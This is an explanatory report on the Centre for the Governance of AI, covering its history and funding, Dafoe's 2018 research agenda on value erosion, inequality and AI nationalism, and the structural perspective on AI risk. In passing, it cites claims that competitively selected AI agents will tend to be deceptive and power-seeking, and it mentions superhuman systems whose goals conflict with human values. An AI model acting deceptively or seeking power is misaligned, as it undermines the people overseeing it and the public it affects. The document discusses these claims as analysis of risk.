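# The Centre for the Governance of AI on societal adaptation and the political economy of advanced AI

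## What the Centre is and the terms its research uses

The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, is a think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its staff study how advanced artificial intelligence affects security and the economy, and how governments and companies could respond. GovAI also runs fellowships that train people for careers in AI governance, the field concerned with the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use AI. Much of its research concerns AI developers, for example how they should test a model before releasing it or when a regulator should step in. A smaller set of papers covers how AI might change economies and the distribution of power, and how societies could adjust. The first of these is a 2018 research agenda by Allan Dafoe, the Centre's founder.

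### From Yale to Oxford to London

The Centre was formed under its current name in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. It succeeded the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale University in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which started at Oxford in 2017. Published accounts of its origin therefore differ. The Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe* places the start at Oxford. The Centre's 2021 announcement that it was leaving Oxford gives 2018 as the founding year, while its current website gives Yale in 2016. The "ten years" that the Centre's staff now count also start at Yale.

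The Centre left Oxford because DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role in 2021. The university would not let him combine that role with his Oxford appointment, on which the Centre's status as an Oxford research center depended. GovAI chose to become an independent nonprofit. Its leaders had already considered a similar move, partly to escape the university's administrative overhead, and by then most of the people in its network worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

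The Centre became independent in two steps. After leaving Oxford, the new nonprofit relied on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that provides a legal and financial home for a project that lacks one. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Centre finished separating from its sponsor, Effective Ventures, in 2024 and set up its own legal entities in the United States and Britain. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) therefore describes 2025 as the first full year of independence, although the Centre had left Oxford four years earlier.

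In April 2025 the British office moved from Oxford to King's Cross in central London because the staff wanted to be nearer to policymakers and a larger pool of recruits. That October the Centre ran its first fellowship in Washington, where it has since opened an office.

### The people behind the main texts

Allan Dafoe was a professor at Yale before 2016 and studied peace between great powers, including how reputation and honor motivate war. He directed the Centre until 2021. At the relaunch he became President, an advisory role, and he left the board in 2024. According to GovAI's *Team* page, he is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind and remains an affiliate of the Centre.

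Ben Garfinkel took over from him. GovAI listed Garfinkel as Acting Director when the nonprofit relaunched, and he is now Executive Director. He belonged to the original Yale group and studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale before doing a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. He researches why wars start and what AI means for security. According to GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel* page, his doctoral thesis was about how economic growth can make relations between countries safer.

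Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote the 2019 essay that set out the structural perspective, an approach to risk that focuses on how technology shapes, and is shaped by, the incentives and environment in which people make decisions. Lawfare's contributor note, *Remco Zwetsloot*, lists him as a doctoral student in political science at Yale, a research fellow at Georgetown University and a research affiliate of the Centre. He was never its director or a founder. He had also worked at OpenAI, according to *Remco Zwetsloot*, his profile at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He later co-founded Horizon, a nonprofit that helps government find people who understand emerging technology, and was running it when The Chronicle of Philanthropy interviewed him for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*.

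His case is fairly typical. The Centre has always worked through a loose network, and in 2021 its leaders expected other organizations to pay most of their collaborators' salaries. A "GovAI paper" may therefore have a staff member as lead author, one staff member among several outside authors, or only affiliates as authors. The economist Anton Korinek led the Centre's work on economics when the nonprofit relaunched. Sam Manning, the first staff researcher to focus on the effects of labor automation, joined later; GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) announced his hiring.

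### Size, money and independence

The Centre is small but has grown quickly. It had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, 30 at the end of that year and 40 at the end of 2025, counting people on visiting positions. The research team grew from 11 to 17 during 2025. Spending almost doubled, from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025. Roughly 60 percent of 2025 spending went to staff and fellows, a fifth to offices and equipment (including the one-off cost of fitting out the London premises), and the rest to contractors, events and travel. The three-month fellowships drew 18,000 applications in 2025. GovAI's report lists 81 fellowship places for that year in one section and 74 in another.

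The Centre is funded by philanthropy. It names its 2025 donors as Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and people who gave through two online donation platforms. The most important of these is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and appears under that name in older documents (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (GiveWell, 2017).

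In its report for 2023, the Centre called Open Philanthropy its largest funder to date. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to the Centre in February 2025 alone, of $2,995,207 for general support and $441,613 for building up the field. Together they equal about 29 percent of the Centre's spending that year, though the Centre need not spend a grant in the year it receives the award. The Centre's managers have treated this reliance on a few donors as a weakness, announcing plans in two successive annual reports to hire a fundraiser to find more.

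The Centre's ties to AI companies have drawn more criticism than its philanthropic funding. In 2021 it announced that Dafoe would help lead it while working at DeepMind. A reader commented on the announcement page that this was a severe conflict of interest, because the Centre researches AI regulation, which can affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI replied that it aimed for a board on which neither industry, policy nor academia had a majority, and that people with a clear conflict over a piece of research would stay out of decisions about it. In the policy it later published, GovAI added that it took no funding from private companies.

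The formal tie is weaker now that Dafoe has left the board, but informal ones remain. Four of the affiliates on the current team page, including Dafoe, work at Google DeepMind, and former fellows have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Centre's researchers also give these companies feedback on their safety policies. These ties are relevant to the Centre's work on sharing windfall profits and on concentrated power, which deals with the profits and power of AI companies, but they don't show that the research is biased.

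### Terms

**Political economy** is the study of how economic arrangements and political power affect each other. An economist might ask how much AI will add to output, while a political economist would also ask who owns the systems that produce the extra output, what the owners can do with the money, and which governments can tax it. The economic and political results have to be worked out together. For example, a company with very large AI profits can afford to lobby against a tax on them, and whether it succeeds affects how much the state can spend on people who lose their jobs.

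**Transformative AI** is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends on AI's effects, so a system that matched experts at every intellectual task could fail to qualify if hardly anybody used it, while a collection of fairly narrow systems could qualify if together they reorganized most of the economy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, usually means a system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. GovAI was using the broader term by January 2019, when its *About Us* page described research on transformative AI that drew on international security, the history of technology, law and public opinion.

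**Labor share** is the part of total income paid to workers; the rest goes mainly to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. If *w* is the average wage, *L* the amount of labor and *Y* total income, then

labor share = *wL* / *Y*

A falling labor share does not by itself make workers poorer. Suppose an economy's income is 100 and the labor share is 60 percent, so workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AI doubles income to 200 while the labor share drops to 40 percent, workers receive 80, a third more than before, and owners receive 120, three times as much. If the share drops to 30 percent instead, workers still receive 60 and the whole gain goes to owners. Below 30 percent, workers receive less than they did at the start. Whether workers gain therefore depends largely on how fast income grows relative to the fall in the labor share, and also on who the owners are, since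 a worker with a pension fund is an owner too. Economists connected with the Centre have used growth models largely to find out when each of these outcomes would occur.

**Diffusion** is the spread of an AI capability to more developers and users. It differs from progress, which raises what the best system can do. Typically a single well-funded company reaches a capability first, at great cost. Chips and training methods then improve, so reaching the same level costs less, and competitors catch up. Some of them may release their models for anyone to download, after which no company controls who uses them or how. A dangerous capability poses a different problem when thousands of people have it than when only three companies do.

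Diffusion is also the reason for distinguishing **rules for AI developers** from **changes in the society that receives AI**. Suppose criminals could use a model that is good at finding software flaws to break into hospital computers. Rules for developers could require the company to test for this skill before release, train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or offer the model only to customers whose identity the company has checked. Changes in society could reduce the harm without changing the model. For example, hospitals could repair their software faster, keep offline copies of patient records and rehearse working without computers.

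**Societal adaptation**, as the later research uses the term, is the second kind of measure, reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Measures that slow a capability's development or keep it in fewer hands therefore don't count, however useful they may be. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and four co-authors, was the only paper on this subject among the six that GovAI highlighted from 2024. It argues that controlling what developers build and release gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control obstructs good uses along with bad ones. It presents adaptation as a complement to this control, which leaves open how far society can rely on adaptation. In its plans for 2026, the Centre uses a related term, "AI resilience", for society's ability to handle AI's negative effects.

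### How far AI has come since the Centre began

The texts span a decade in which AI changed greatly, so the date of each one matters. In 2016 the most impressive systems played the board game Go and Atari video games. Garfinkel, looking back in the GovAI report for 2025, called them "more or less toys", scientific marvels with little practical use. Dafoe's 2018 agenda was therefore about systems that nobody had yet built. At the start of 2025 Garfinkel could type a short prompt and get back an undergraduate-level research report or the code for a complex video game. A year later people without technical training were making complex software with AI, experienced engineers were handing over more and more of their work to it, and both attackers and defenders in computer security had begun to use it seriously.

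Capabilities have advanced a long way again since then. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the figure was about one hour in March 2025. It has since risen to many hours, and the strongest models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, and more than a billion people use it. Diffusion has kept up fairly well, with the best models that anyone can download, most of them Chinese, some months behind the best commercial ones.

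## Political economy in the 2018 research agenda

Much of the Centre's later economic research takes up questions listed in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from August of that year. The agenda contains many more questions than findings. Dafoe wrote it to introduce researchers to a field that barely existed. He focused on extreme risks because he thought that preventing risks often requires an earlier start than seizing opportunities, and that markets are less likely to deal with risks. He did not mean that extreme risks were likely, or even that they mattered most.

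He set a lower bar for transformative AI than the one in the previous section. AI that radically changed welfare, wealth or power would qualify, even if the changes fell short of another industrial revolution. He wanted researchers to notice small beginnings, since the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

### Three clusters and four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe divided the field into three clusters and compared them to the work of building a new city. Research on the technical landscape, which covers what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it would be to make safe, is like studying the strength and price of steel. AI politics covers the different aims of companies, governments, publics and researchers, who are like the city's developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance is like the master plan they would agree on if they could cooperate. Nearly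 all the political economy is in the AI politics cluster, under domestic politics and international political economy. That cluster also includes international security.

The agenda lists four sources of catastrophic risk. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow. AI could cause a war between great powers, for example by giving one side an advantage in striking first or by making a crisis move too fast for people to manage. Companies could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values, which is more likely if they are racing and skimp on safety. Finally, competition could gradually wear away the things people care about, a process Dafoe called value erosion.

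In all four cases, much of the harm falls on people who did not cause it, including people in other countries and later generations. He therefore looked to institutions for the remedy, and thought the right ones might be nearly sufficient. The agenda also has an early version of the distinction between accidents and "systemic" risks, which he and Zwetsloot developed the next year.

### How competition could erode values

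Value erosion happens when each competitor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between pursuing what it ultimately values and keeping up with its rivals. It doesn't require an accident, war or tyrant. Safety is the usual example, because a company that spends six months testing a model may lose its lead to one that doesn't. In *AI Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) extended the argument to anything of value that reduces a competitor's performance in a high-stakes contest. His examples include privacy, sustainability and relative equality.

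Suppose two companies split a market equally and both protect their users' privacy, which makes their products somewhat worse. If one of them stops, its product improves and it takes customers from the other, which then has to stop too. They again split the market equally, but neither protects privacy. Neither can safely go back alone, because a company that protects privacy while its competitor doesn't will lose customers until its values hardly affect the market. Dafoe later described this selection effect to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, saying that groups that don't adopt an advantageous technology eventually lose their resources to a group that has.

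A law that binds both companies solves the problem within a country, but nobody can pass such a law for rival great powers, and their rivalry can also weaken domestic rules. Dafoe cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before the US Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to reply that this would undermine a "key asset for America" and strengthen Chinese companies.

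Dafoe roughly estimated how much safety competitors would give up, using a model called the war of attrition, in which two players keep raising the risk until one concedes. If both are rational and understand the game, each typically bids a third of what the prize is worth to them. The model implies that a leader would accept up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war if they thought winning the AI race would improve on the status quo by as much as the status quo improves on nuclear war. Dafoe expected real leaders to do worse, since they would be playing for the first time, might misjudge each other's risks, and might care about honor or simply about winning.

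History seems to count against the idea, since centuries of economic and military competition have left most people richer and freer. Dafoe replied that life did not obviously get better after the invention of farming. He also argued that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made workers more productive, so countries needed educated, free and supportive citizens to be rich and strong. If AI replaces more labor than it assists, governments may need their citizens less. This second reply answers the objection only if AI does mostly replace labor, and it isn't evidence that erosion is already under way. Dafoe said that the mechanism needed much more work.

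Later writers have developed the idea in different ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites unpublished notes on value erosion that Dafoe wrote in 2019. It acknowledges that competition also lowers prices and favors true ideas in science, but warns that during explosive growth competition could push people to hand more and more of society's functions to AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) goes further, claiming that companies and governments will choose whichever AI agents beat their rivals and that these agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Dafoe's version doesn't depend on this claim, because even perfectly obedient AI could erode values if the people giving it orders were under enough pressure.

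### What keeps a government liberal and democratic

On domestic politics, Dafoe picked out six factors that seemed especially important to whether a government is liberal and democratic, and that AI could plausibly change:

1. Control of wealth. AI may shift income and assets toward the people who own it.
2. Surveillance. Emails, search queries, face recognition and phone tracking could together reveal what people do, what they intend and whom they know. The first effect is probably to strengthen the authorities. Some forms of encryption might soften this, by letting a computer search for evidence of a crime without anyone reading the underlying data.
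3. Repression. Dictators have needed soldiers who will obey an order to put down a revolt. Autonomous weapons could remove this check.
4. Persuasion. A state that can profile people and map their social networks could also tailor messages to them, and break up groups that oppose it.
5. Personal advisors. AI could help citizens take part in politics with better information and less effort.
6. Collective action. Software could bring together people who share a neglected position. A voter might promise to support a third-party candidate if 40 percent of the electorate does the same.

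The first four mostly favor states and elites, while the last two favor citizens. Dafoe thought the order in which they arrive could matter, and he guessed that useful advisors would come late because they seemed to need something close to AGI. That guess looks too pessimistic. A voter can already ask a chatbot to explain a bill, although the company that runs the chatbot influences how it answers.

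Dafoe was more confident about inequality, which he thought AI was "very likely" to increase. Digital products cost almost nothing to copy, so the best one can take most of its market, and AI widens the range of products that can be digital. He also expected AI to displace middle-class workers, at a time when the replacement jobs tended to pay less. Labor's share of income was already falling, and because capital ownership is much more unequal than wages, a further fall would increase inequality.

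Dafoe saw early signs that automation was changing politics. Thewissen and Rueda, using surveys from 17 European countries, found more support for redistribution among people whose jobs were easier to automate. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that exposure to automation in 15 European democracies was associated with support for nationalist and radical-right parties. In the United States, Frey, Chen and Berger found a similar association with votes for Donald Trump in 2016. These are correlations, and they suggest that automation can lead to different political demands.

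Public opinion can also change policy against leaders' wishes. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, US intelligence already knew about the program, and the Eisenhower administration tried to play down the launch. Within months the public reaction had redirected American technology policy and led to the creation of ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe wanted researchers to anticipate a similar reaction to AI, partly because he feared hasty regulation. In slides for a later talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, he reported that concern about AI in his opinion surveys was concentrated among women and among people who were poorer, less educated or had no background in computer science.

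### Oligopoly, AI nationalism and the tax race

The international questions start from returns to scale. A company with good AI attracts customers, whose data improve the AI, which attracts more customers. Developing the service is expensive but serving one more person is cheap, so a newcomer has to spend heavily before it can compete. Dafoe thought a few companies might end up with most of the world's income from AI services. In the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he called this a natural global oligopoly and cited Google, Facebook and Amazon as companies already very hard to challenge in their core business.

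When an industry has room for only a few very profitable companies, governments have a reason to want them at home, and a subsidy or a closed market may decide which country gets them. Economists call this strategic-trade theory, and Dafoe used it to explain AI nationalism, in which countries spend heavily to build and keep their own AI companies. China had kept out Google and Facebook while its own companies grew. Smaller countries had a harder choice. Canada could pay to train researchers who might then leave for Silicon Valley, but DeepMind had recently opened two Canadian offices, which suggested that investing outside the main centers could succeed.

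Taxation connects the domestic and international questions. A government that wants to retrain or support displaced workers needs revenue. The obvious source is the companies that profit from AI, but they might leave if taxed. Suppose two countries each host AI companies with profits of 100 and tax them at 25 percent, so each collects 25. If one cuts its rate to 15 percent and all the profits move there, it collects 30 and the other collects nothing. The other then has to undercut it, and rates keep falling.

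The result changes if the profits are hard to move. If only a tenth of them can leave, the country that cuts its rate collects 15 percent of 110, or 16.5, which is less than it would have collected at its original rate. Dafoe asked, but did not answer, whether AI companies were similarly hard to move or whether countries would need to negotiate and enforce a global tax system. He also raised the related danger that countries would race to cut welfare spending, mainly when discussing slow scenarios, in which other forms of transformative AI stay decades away.

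### When change outruns institutions

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) considered a much faster transition. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and Carrick Flynn worked with Dafoe in its governance program. The three began the paper in 2016. They assumed that superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human thinking, is coming this century, and examined how that should change what people want from policy.

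The method does not require choosing an ideology. Suppose somebody now gives economic equality a weight of *X*, and the special circumstances of the transition, *Y*, change that weight to *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). If people with very different starting weights would all shift in a similar direction, they can agree on the direction without agreeing on where to end up. The paper's term for this, "vector field", comes from the mathematical object that assigns a direction to every point.

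One such direction is to reduce turbulence. Institutions and agreements rest on assumptions about the world, and very rapid change can make those assumptions false before anyone renegotiates. Agreements then weaken, long-range planning gets harder, and countries or groups lose gains they could have made by cooperating. Within countries, legislators may rush through bad rules, or good rules may fall behind the technology. Bostrom and colleagues thought the danger was greater between countries, which have weaker shared institutions and usually take years or decades to work out new norms and treaties.

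The paper's remedies are in tension. It calls for enough continuity for people to rely on existing arrangements, but also for governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global rules faster than treaties allow. A government with those powers could use them to remove the safeguards that continuity is meant to protect. The paper does recognize that the transition could undermine consent and accountability, but it leaves others to develop concrete policies.

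Rapid change could also alter who holds wealth and power. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, where fewer people hold more, from permutation, where others replace today's rich and powerful. They think extreme versions of both are more likely than in ordinary times, but don't predict that either will happen. Since nobody yet knows who will gain, most people would benefit from agreeing in advance to share some of the gains, much as they benefit from insurance.

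Economic growth could also make sharing wealth cheap relative to world output. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would have cost about $304 trillion, nearly four times world output. If the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, the same payments would take 5 percent of output. The paper suggests that whether the rich give anything at all would then matter more than whether they are very generous.

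### The agenda's two conditions in 2026

Dafoe wrote that the domestic questions were generally less relevant if timelines were short, for example if AGI came within ten years. In the survey he relied on, the typical AI researcher gave only about a 10 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within a decade. Ten years from the agenda's publication is August 2028.

The case no longer looks so unlikely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think AI will probably become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather have it than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gave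 a median forecast of 2050 for when AI would surpass the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the evidence that led Lifland and his colleagues to shorten their forecast. Its members also belong to groups that have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that both AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had expected too little, with the superforecasters furthest off.

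Read literally, the ten-year condition would now be a reason to give domestic politics less attention. Dafoe didn't explain it, but he may have thought that inequality and public opinion change governments too slowly to matter if AGI is close. That makes sense for a question such as how a falling labor share reshapes political parties over thirty years, but less sense for surveillance or robotic repression, which a government could deploy in a few years. Dafoe said in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that the algorithms of 2018 could already produce extreme risks of this kind, along with mass displacement, if given more data, sensors and computing power. And if Bostrom and colleagues are right about turbulence, a faster transition puts more strain on domestic institutions. Short timelines therefore seem a better reason to reorder the domestic questions than to set them aside.

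The other condition was that international political economy would be most relevant until AI gave a strategic military benefit, after which Dafoe expected security to dominate economic decisions or at least heavily shape them. It is hard to say when a benefit becomes strategic, and governments acted without settling the question. By 2022, Dafoe could point to American efforts to block China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, which a Dutch company makes, and to a plan to spend about $50 billion on chip production at home. He noted that most of this rivalry was about supply chains and industry rather than weapons. In the agenda, he had already warned that the mere perception of military potential could be enough to change the world order.

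The economic questions remain, but governments now decide many of them partly on security grounds. This probably strengthens AI nationalism, and it gives companies an argument against taxes and antitrust cases, which is the same argument that appears in Zuckerberg's notes. Its effect on the tax race is less clear. A company that can't legally take its chips or models abroad can't threaten to leave as credibly, so its government could tax it more heavily if willing. But export controls don't stop a company from booking its profits in another country.

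## The structural perspective on AI risk

In its part on AI safety, the 2018 agenda briefly distinguished "AI systemic risks" from accident risks. Dafoe used "accident risk" to mean a risk from a particular AI system that somebody designed on purpose. A systemic risk comes from many agents competing and cooperating, and AI makes it worse. The harm may be an old one. His example was a nuclear war that nobody wants, which would become more likely if AI changed the military balance faster than governments could develop the norms and institutions to cope. The summary of his interview with Wiblin and Harris that year also used "systemic" for mass unemployment and oligopoly.

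Less than six months after the agenda came out, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) expanded the passage into an article for Lawfare, a website about national security law and policy. *Thinking About Risks From AI* replaced "systemic risks" with a "structural perspective", which centers on people's incentives and environment. GovAI lists the article among its own research.

### Looking past the last link in the chain

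By 2019, people commonly divided AI risk into accident risk and misuse risk. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. People worried about accidents try to make AI systems easier to understand and less likely to fail in new situations, while those worried about misuse try to keep dangerous tools from people who would abuse them, for example by reviewing research before publication.

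Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this work was useful but complained that it concentrates on the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. The chain of causes is often much longer, and governments could intervene at many earlier points.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the perspectives by asking what would happen if one person acted differently. Someone thinking about misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives or access, while someone thinking about accidents imagines a more patient, competent or careful engineer. Either change could greatly reduce the chance of harm. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would have little effect on the risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set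 off the snow.

A hypothetical example illustrates the test. Suppose ten companies each skip a safety check to keep up with the others, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 40 percent. If one company eliminates its own risk, this falls only to 37 percent. If a law makes all ten run a check that halves each company's risk, it falls to 22 percent. But if there are only two companies, one of them eliminating its own risk cuts the total roughly in half, from just under 10 percent to 5. How much one company can reduce the total risk depends on how many others are in the same position, so a risk can be more or less structural.

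Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railways before the First World War. On a prominent account of the war's origins, armies depended on railway schedules that interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Leaders who mostly feared attack, and were unsure what their neighbors would do, had little room to wait or to make a limited move. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped start the war and widen it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered. A single example also can't show how common such structural causes are.

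Dafoe later gave a less disputed example, the combustion engine. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he listed urban sprawl, strategic bombers, blitzkrieg and climate change among the risks that arose from it. It is hard to blame any one person or group for these, or to find a moment just before the harm when someone could have intervened.

### How AI changes the pressures on people

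The article deals with influence in two directions. In one, AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, pushing even competent and well-meaning ones toward dangerous choices. The main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a country could still fire after a nuclear attack. AI could help a rival track missiles and submarines that used to be safe, by collecting and processing far more data. A country that feared losing its weapons would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

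The resulting war might not involve AI weapons, and no AI system would have failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was. The pressure comes from the fear that nuclear weapons are vulnerable, so AI that couldn't find a submarine might do the same damage if leaders believed it could.

They saw a similar danger in the cybersecurity dilemma. States already have reasons to break into each other's networks before a crisis, and the target can't easily tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack. The pressure to break in first grows if AI strengthens attackers more than defenders, a question Garfinkel and Dafoe examined in a separate model of attack and defense.

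Outside security, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned monopoly, job displacement and the erosion of privacy. All of these can happen without malice, though malicious people can make some of them worse.

### How existing pressures change AI

Society also influences AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

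Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted that more and better engineers might have helped. But they argued that career and market pressures had raised the risk, so technical improvements alone would not be enough.

The crash fits their own test poorly. If one manager had insisted on leaving the brake on, the pedestrian would probably have lived. The test works better for the number of such deaths across the industry, because a manager at another company under the same pressure might also turn the brake off. So whether the crash counts as structural depends on whether the aim is to explain this death or to predict how many more there will be.

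States face a similar trade-off between safety and performance with autonomous weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, knew that these weapons could cause accidents. He still thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. A country can't remove this pressure by being careful on its own, and it may lose a war if it tries.

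### Norms, institutions and social scientists

For competition within a country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed regulation and liability rules that apply to every competitor. They thought the biggest practical obstacle was regulators' lack of money and expertise. Between countries, as with value erosion, no authority can impose such rules.

They recommended bringing social scientists and historians into AI policy and spending more time on collective norms and institutions, both of which could begin at once. People worried about misuse were learning from fields such as biotechnology, and people worried about accidents were consulting engineers, but few were consulting those who study how wars, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. Norms and institutions needed more attention because many "AI for good" projects involved only a single company or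 country.

An international agreement would need a shared definition of the problem, consensus on limits, a technical way to monitor them, and the political means to punish countries that exceed them. Even then it might fail. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took hope from the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. The United States left the missile treaty in 2002, but the treaty still shows that rivals can buy time, which is roughly all Zwetsloot and Dafoe claimed for it.

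The article explains the problem much better than it explains what to do about it. It doesn't propose a particular norm or institution, and most of its advice is about who should start working on one. It argues for starting early because 2019 was relatively calm, and countries would do badly if they had to settle how to negotiate during a crisis.

### A third category or a way of looking at all risks

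Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a perspective that should complement the misuse and accident perspectives. Dafoe's wording was looser in the 2020 essay, where he wrote of "structural risks" alongside misuse risks and accident risks. That sounds like a third category, although he also called all three "lenses".

The difference matters for anyone deciding what to fund or study, because asking what share of AI risk is structural makes sense only if structural risk is a category. The question has no answer if it is a perspective, since the Uber crash can be an accident and also have structural causes.

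*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, favors treating structural risk as a perspective rather than a category. It recommends asking how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. The category can still be defined as the risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries will be vague.

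The post describes two groups of risk that the structural perspective brings out, and they match the article's two directions. In "AI risks with structural causes", the harm comes from AI, but incentives helped bring it about. For example, researchers who gain prestige by publishing may spread language models that others use for mass misinformation. In "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", the immediate harm need not involve AI, as with a nuclear war after AI has exposed a country's missiles. Both groups overlap with accident and misuse but also include cases that are neither, such as competent, well-meaning companies and governments gradually handing control to AI because they can't otherwise keep up.

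The lead author later doubted that even this much theory was useful. Replying to a comment, they wrote that talking about structure mainly added a confusing abstraction. The important point, in their view, was that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. Sorting each risk by its main cause seemed unnecessary to them, since it was unclear what it would mean for a risk to come "mostly" from one cause.

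This version is easier to use, but it leaves out some sources of risk. Competitive incentives were only one of the eight structural sources that Dafoe (2019) listed in slides for a talk. The others included high uncertainty, unclear responsibility, irreversible achievements and the speed of change. A government that doesn't know whether its submarines are still hidden has an information problem as well as an incentive problem, and better information might help where a fine or a subsidy would not.

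The right response also depends on the kind of AI one expects. In the 2020 essay, Dafoe argued that someone who expects a single superintelligent system to emerge suddenly and soon should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, and on their culture and safety skills. Someone who expects AI to spread through society as electricity did should invest more broadly, because existing institutions will have more influence on the outcome. He thought both possibilities deserved work. Even in the first case, a race could push those few groups to cut corners.

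### Krueger's attack on "accident" and "misuse"

AI researcher David Krueger (2023) wrote in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that most existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) is structural, like climate change. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stopped them, because people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

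The usual terms for AI risk, "accident" and "misuse", do not describe structural risk. Krueger argued that calling a painfully obvious risk an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable and absolves the people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. He later clarified that he objected less to either word than to presenting them as the only options.

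Many of the replies were about what "accident" means. John Wentworth wrote that in engineering it usually refers to an obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded as if no particular person or organization had done wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point about rhetoric, but answered that "accident" leads people to think developers merely need to be more careful, when the incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

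Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between accident and misuse. Newcomers often assume that a warning about AI killing everyone is about someone who wants that to happen, so he needed a way to say that the builders might not want it. But he came to agree that the two categories don't cover everything. If two countries fight a war with AGI on both sides and humanity dies in the crossfire, the AI may have done what its designers asked, and neither country was necessarily a "bad actor".

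Krueger was right that some people use "accident" in the sense he disliked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as unintentional failures that happen even though developers mean well and follow reasonable safety practices. By that definition, the Uber crash was not an accident, because turning off an emergency brake to look good is not a reasonable safety practice. It was not misuse either. But Dafoe's 2020 essay defines accidents as harms that developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented, so an accident can still be the developers' fault.

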